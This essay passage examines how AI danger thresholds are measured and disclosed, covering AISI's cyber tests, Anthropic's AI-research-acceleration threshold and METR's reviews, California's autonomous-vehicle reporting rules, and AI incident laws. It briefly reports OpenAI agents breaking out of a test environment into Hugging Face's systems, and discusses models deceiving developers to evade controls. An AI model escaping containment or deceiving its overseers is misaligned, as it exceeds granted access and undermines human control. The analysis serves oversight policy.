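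A danger threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator has said it will require stronger safeguards. Suppose a company had promised to add those safeguards once a model completed Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol's result would have given no warning, and the next model tested would have been far past the threshold. Counting the steps a model completes gives earlier warning. On average, Opus 4.6 got halfway through The Last Ones at a time when no model had finished it.

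The threshold also has to leave time to act. In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber ability doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, according to the news site gentic.news. At that pace, ability more than doubles in the five months it took to build Zero Energy. If new safeguards take six months to put in place, ability will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, before they are ready. The warning would then have to come at about 40 percent of the level considered dangerous.

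The Decoder reported in May that the newest models had saturated AISI's tests and departed so sharply from earlier trends that forecasts had become unreliable. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to hold for much longer. The measurement problem extends beyond hacking, since Kinniment and colleagues describe the abilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure."

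In this case, OpenAI did not depend on AISI's range to judge whether the threshold had been reached. It had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber ability when it launched the model in November, and AISI said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. But a company that preferred to wait for a public test would have had two more weeks without one.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research

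Some thresholds concern a trend instead of a single model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety rules, includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The fear is that development will become too fast for people to follow. In a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic warned that it might "lose visibility" over processes that people would then struggle to understand and control.

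Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains the two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. A doubling counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. The doubling need not have happened yet, because the policy applies if the company will "observe or expect" one.

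METR's reviews show how hard it is to establish that a company is below such a line. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and had counted one missing response as a negative answer. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating a key field.

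By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into Anthropic's products, and the company said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low. The company was less sure of that rating than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests, and a test that every new model passes can't show that any of them is safe.

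METR then sent the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They studied internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main measure was an index that combines benchmark scores. METR compared its growth since October 2025 with its earlier growth, and the answer depended on the method:

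| Basis | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 times |
| METR's main estimate, October | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes were probably more important in late 2025.

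The dispute over August is about the difference between 1.97 and 2. The phrase "less than a factor of 2" was accurate, but it did not show how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called the "early warning threshold," and that the public report had understated the acceleration.

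Anthropic took its August position because it was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came from causes other than AI, and because its leading indicators pointed to a factor below 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards the view that the company had not yet crossed the line in July, and the disagreement was over how much doubt to admit.

Ajeya Cotra (2026) went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluding that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was writing personally and had not seen the redacted evidence. She also argued that doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Progress depends on both computing power and better methods, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods must improve two to three times as fast. Finding better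 methods takes both experiments and labour. If the two matter equally, labour must become four to nine times as productive, which is the square of two to three. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra put the productivity multiple today at about ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold gain, which Cotra found surprisingly close to her own figure. That agreement deserves only a little weight, because people can badly misjudge how much AI speeds them up, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did, and Cotra's figure depends on a simple formula.

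On 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The next day, five days after METR's reports, it said in an amended filing that the company had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ..." rather than on observations of current models. Zinner pointed out that both statements can be true, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

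The case for using expectations is that a faster benchmark trend shows up only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic's filings support this. In October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had happened before.

However, outsiders cannot check an expectation. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The information METR could not share included forecasts for future models. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Anthropic's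 determination also appeared in a document for investors, some of whom may welcome faster progress, although Anthropic presented it there as a risk.

### Waiting for proof or acting on doubt

A developer can wait to add safeguards until a test proves that a model is dangerous, or add them whenever tests fail to rule out the danger. Waiting for proof keeps costs down and gives critics something definite to examine. Acting on doubt protects against tests that are too weak or too late, but taken literally it would require safeguards for every model, because no number of failed attacks can rule out a later success. The developer therefore has to decide how much doubt is acceptable.

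An invented example shows how the choice works. Before testing, experts think there is a 20 percent chance that a model can carry out a certain attack with a 5 percent success rate per try, and an 80 percent chance that it cannot do it at all. The tester runs 12 attempts and all fail. The chance that the model has the ability is now:

(0.2 × 0.54) / (0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8) = 0.12

After 60 failures, the chance would be about 1 percent. If the expected harm from leaving the ability unguarded is 50 times the cost of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worth adding whenever the chance is above 2 percent. A developer who waited for proof would add no safeguards after either 12 or 60 failures. One who weighed the expected harm against the cost would add them after 12 failures but could do without them after 60.

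The extra attempts help only if they could have succeeded. If the tester used a poor scaffold or too small a budget, all 60 attempts may have failed for the same reason, and the real chance of success could still be well above 1 percent. This is why METR's complaints about Anthropic's survey mattered even though METR agreed with the conclusion.

The 20 percent and the factor of 50 are also guesses, and people who want to slow or speed up development will guess differently. Besides costing money, safeguards can hinder defenders, because the abilities that help attackers also help defenders find and repair flaws. Rivals may not adopt the same safeguards. Anthropic's policy sets out demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

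These objections are strongest against expensive measures, such as withholding a model from everyone, and weak against cheap ones that a company can reverse. For example, a company hardly needs proof of danger before it starts recording all its critical development work. Anthropic plans to do this after it meets its threshold, and to use AI to look for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

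Safeguards also have to work once a company has decided to use them. Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In 2026, it found that these filters had not been running on contractors' conversations for 11 months, a total of 133 million conversations. AISI had turned the safeguards off, so its result on Zero Energy gives no information about this kind of failure.

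## Designing public reporting rules that stay informative

On 28 April 2026, California replaced disengagement reports with several narrower measures. The new measures fix some of the old metric's faults but repeat others in a new form. AI developers now face their own disclosure laws, which can fail in similar ways.

### Why California dropped the metric

The California DMV's April 2025 proposal would have kept and expanded disengagement reports. Companies objected that drivers often disengage for discretionary or routine reasons, so the count was less relevant to safety than other measures. The DMV agreed, writing that it no longer considered disengagements "the most meaningful metric" of safety performance, and removed them from the revised proposal in December 2025.

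The industry also complained about the workload. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the carmakers' trade association, called an earlier draft's expanded reporting requirements "impracticable and overly burdensome," though it agreed that the DMV should have the data it needs to assess safety. The law firm Covington noted that the final rules still overlap with federal crash reporting.

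San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the DMV to specify rates for collisions, injuries, deaths, immobilised vehicles and disengagements, and to collect all the data needed to calculate them (SFCTA, 2025). A bill in the California Legislature's 2023–24 session would have extended disengagement reports to commercial services, but it did not become law.

The companies were right that the old count mixed precautions with near-crashes, but this was partly a result of their own lobbying. In 2018, the DMV dropped a field for safety-related disengagements after Apple and others objected to the proposed details. The DMV could have restored that field and kept the full count.

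### What companies report now

The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* covers testing, and its *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* covers commercial services and cars sold to the public.

| Measure | What counts | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the automation from driving reliably, and the person in the driver's seat takes over | Testers with safety drivers, monthly; Level 3 deployments, quarterly |
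| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, cannot continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless testers, monthly; Level 4 and 5 deployments, quarterly |
| Hard braking | The automation cuts speed by at least 3 metres per second, braking at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the limit is 35 mph or higher | All testers, monthly |
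| Collision | Any crash in California that the federal order covers | All permit holders, by the federal deadlines |
| Miles travelled | Each vehicle's automated miles | All testers, monthly; deployments, quarterly |

Applicants for any of these permits must also describe their safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They submit a description of the evidence rather than all of it, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review that description. The DMV dropped a plan to make companies send an update within ten business days of any material change. A deployment permit doesn't expire, so the description can become outdated unless the company applies to change its service or the DMV requests a new description.

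The safety case matters because the minimum test mileage proves little. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a light vehicle needs 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. At the human rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have about 0.2 police-reportable crashes over that distance, so a record with no crashes gives almost no evidence about the vehicle's crash rate.

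### Who decides that the system failed

Under the new rule, a company must report a system failure whatever its simulations predict would have happened next. It can no longer leave out a failure because the car avoided a pedestrian in the simulation. But the company still judges whether there was a malfunction.

Suppose the sensors and computers all work, but the software wrongly predicts that a cyclist will stop, and the safety driver brakes. The definition can be read narrowly, so that nothing malfunctioned because the software ran as designed, or broadly, so that the system failed because it was not driving reliably. The DMV's list of causes favours the broad reading, since it includes software issues and the actions of other road users, but the wording of the definition allows either.

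The Munich field test, with 30 disengagements in 236 kilometres, shows how much the reported failure rate depends on which disengagements count. A company that left out only the six needless takeovers would report 24 failures, or one every 9.8 kilometres. A company that counted only broken equipment might report just the two lost connections between software and vehicle, or one every 118 kilometres. The eight times the van got stuck could go unreported, because the company could say that nothing had malfunctioned, and the term "immobilisation" does not apply to a car with a safety driver.

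Precautionary takeovers also go unreported. This removes a lot of noise, but nobody outside the company can now see how many takeovers it classified as precautions. The DMV can demand sensor data about a reported failure, but it has no routine way to learn about failures a company didn't report.

Hard braking is better defined, because a computer can find every case in the car's records. The DMV also requires the company to name the object that triggered the braking, or to state that the system recognised none, which would reveal cars that brake for shadows. But a car that fails to brake when it should adds nothing to the count, and a company can lower its count by making the car brake more gently, as Uber's engineers did before the Tempe crash. The speed-limit condition excludes many city streets. Commercial services have no continuing duty to report hard braking, so Waymo's commercial fleet,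 which drives most of the state's automated miles, is exempt.

Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. These notices are a new measure that originates outside the companies. After a traffic stop, however, the company is responsible for sending the notice to the DMV, and the officer doesn't have to send a copy. If officers also sent copies, the DMV could check that companies forward every notice.

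### Stuck cars and remote help

Before 2026, the DMV learned about immobilised cars only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Companies must now report how long each car was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. Disengagements and crash rates don't capture such failures.

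The definition still leaves out most remote help. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. But the California State Assembly paper also reports that the cars eventually completed their trips. Under the new definition, a car that drove on by itself after a remote worker's advice was not immobilised, however long it had blocked the road.

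The reporting form adds to the confusion by listing "moved by command issued by the remote assistant" as one way a stuck car might leave the lane, though the definition seems to exclude such cases. Two companies could interpret the definition differently and report very different totals for the same night. A rule that counted every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane would avoid the problem.

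California collects figures on remote assistance, but through its utilities commission, so readers have to combine two agencies' data to see how much help the cars need.

### Miles, places and public access

Federal rules still don't require companies to report their mileage or whether a human was supervising, which is why IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo. California now collects automated miles under every permit and separates testing with a safety driver from driverless testing, so researchers can calculate crash rates within the state, but the federal gap remains elsewhere.

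The new data also don't show where miles were driven. Companies that test must give the location of each failure, immobilisation and hard-braking event to four decimal places of latitude and longitude, or within about 11 metres, but they report miles only as a total for each vehicle. An analyst could therefore map every failure in San Francisco but could not calculate the city's failure rate. A company that moved its cars to easier roads would still appear to improve.

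Public access is uncertain because the reporting sections require companies to submit data but do not require the DMV to publish it. Companies mark what they consider confidential and justify each redaction, and the public may be able to get the redacted version through a records request. In a separate case in August 2025, SFCTA (2025) asked for a table showing which fields of companies' annual reports were public. A similar table for the DMV data would prevent a dispute over every request.

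The change from disengagement reports to system failure reports will apparently leave the public with neither measure for almost nine months of testing. The last disengagement reports, which California DMV (2026) released in February, end on 30 November 2025. The duty to report system failures began in late August 2026, 120 days after the new rules took effect. Because companies never reported both measures for the same period, nobody can work out how many old disengagements correspond to one new system failure.

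### What AI developers must disclose

Three sets of rules now cover test results and incidents at the largest AI developers:

| Rules | Status | Test results | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model | To the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
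| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, with a start date of 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's after amendments | To the state within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Published in July 2025; voluntary, but the law behind it is binding, with enforcement powers from August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models send a detailed report to the EU's AI Office | To the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

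SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Both state laws could change, because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A developer can decline to sign the EU code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that it complies with EU law.

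### The same questions for AI

SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and a catastrophe that the law was meant to prevent. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

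Two events in 2026 show what this definition leaves out. OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Assuming nobody was hurt, that incident would have met the definition only under the deception clause, and OpenAI would have had to judge whether the agents had deceived it and whether the risk was materially higher. Anthropic went 11 months without biological-weapon filters on contractors' conversations, which would fit none of the four categories unless serious harm had followed. Both events were near misses, like those a safety driver's takeover can reveal. The EU code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured, so the break-in might have counted under it.

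Narrow definitions of what must be reported are useful because an agency that received a report of every blocked request would soon stop reading them. But a law that requires reports only after serious harm will produce very few, and years without a report would not show that the models were safe.

None of the three sets of rules requires developers to publish both the number of incidents and how much their models were used. Suppose one developer reports six incidents in 600 million hours of agent work and another reports two in 50 million. The second has a third as many incidents but four times the rate. Hours monitored are a more useful denominator than hours of use, because a developer that monitors only a tenth of its agents will miss most of what they do.

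For test results, exposure means the number of attempts, the computing budget and the number of model versions tried. SB 53 requires a summary but does not specify these details. AISI's report on its Zero Energy range gives the number of attempts and the median cost, which makes it a better example to follow than a statement that a developer tested for cyber risk.

Outsiders have limited access under all three. SB 53 makes developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part, but it doesn't require them to use any. It exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only anonymised totals. A developer can redact its published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years. The EU code goes further. It expects outside evaluation of the riskiest models,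 with exceptions, and gives the AI Office much more detail than the public gets. A regulator with access could have examined the evidence that Anthropic redacted from the public version of METR's review.

AI rules make it easier to replace a measure that is no longer informative than California's old driving rule did. Under SB 53, developers set out their own tests in a published safety framework, and the law names no benchmark. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and explain material changes, but they can drop a test that every model passes without waiting for new legislation. Waymo and Cruise were criticising disengagement rates in early 2020, and California took six more years to abolish them. AI tests stop being informative much faster, as Zero Energy did, so a test fixed by law could be useless before the law took effect. However, the developer also chooses the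 replacement, and may choose an easier one.

### A specification for a reporting rule

A rule for either field could have seven parts, each with a cost:

1. Define the event by something that a machine or a bystander can observe, such as a stop of more than two minutes or an agent gaining access that it was not given. This brings in many trivial events, and a fixed threshold will miss some serious ones just below it.
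2. Require a count of all such events, and let the company grade their severity without deleting any. Grading takes skilled staff, so a large company could grade a random sample.
3. Require exposure in the same categories as the events: miles by type of road and city, or monitored agent hours by type of task. This reveals where a company operates and what its customers do, which rivals would like to know.
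4. Count human help separately, including advice that never interrupts the automation. If regulators treat a high count as a failure, companies may design systems that ask for help too rarely, so this figure should not have a target.
5. Let an independent auditor draw a random sample from the raw records, including events that the company classed as routine. If the auditor checks 60 of those and finds no mistakes, the true share of mistakes is probably below 5 percent. Audits cost money and expose confidential data to more people.
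6. Publish by default, with a list of the fields that companies may withhold. Some commercial secrets will leak, and details of security failures may have to wait until someone has fixed them.
7. Set a date for reviewing the measure, and run any replacement alongside it for a year. Companies would have to maintain two reporting systems during that year, and regulators would have to keep publishing a number they had already decided to abandon.
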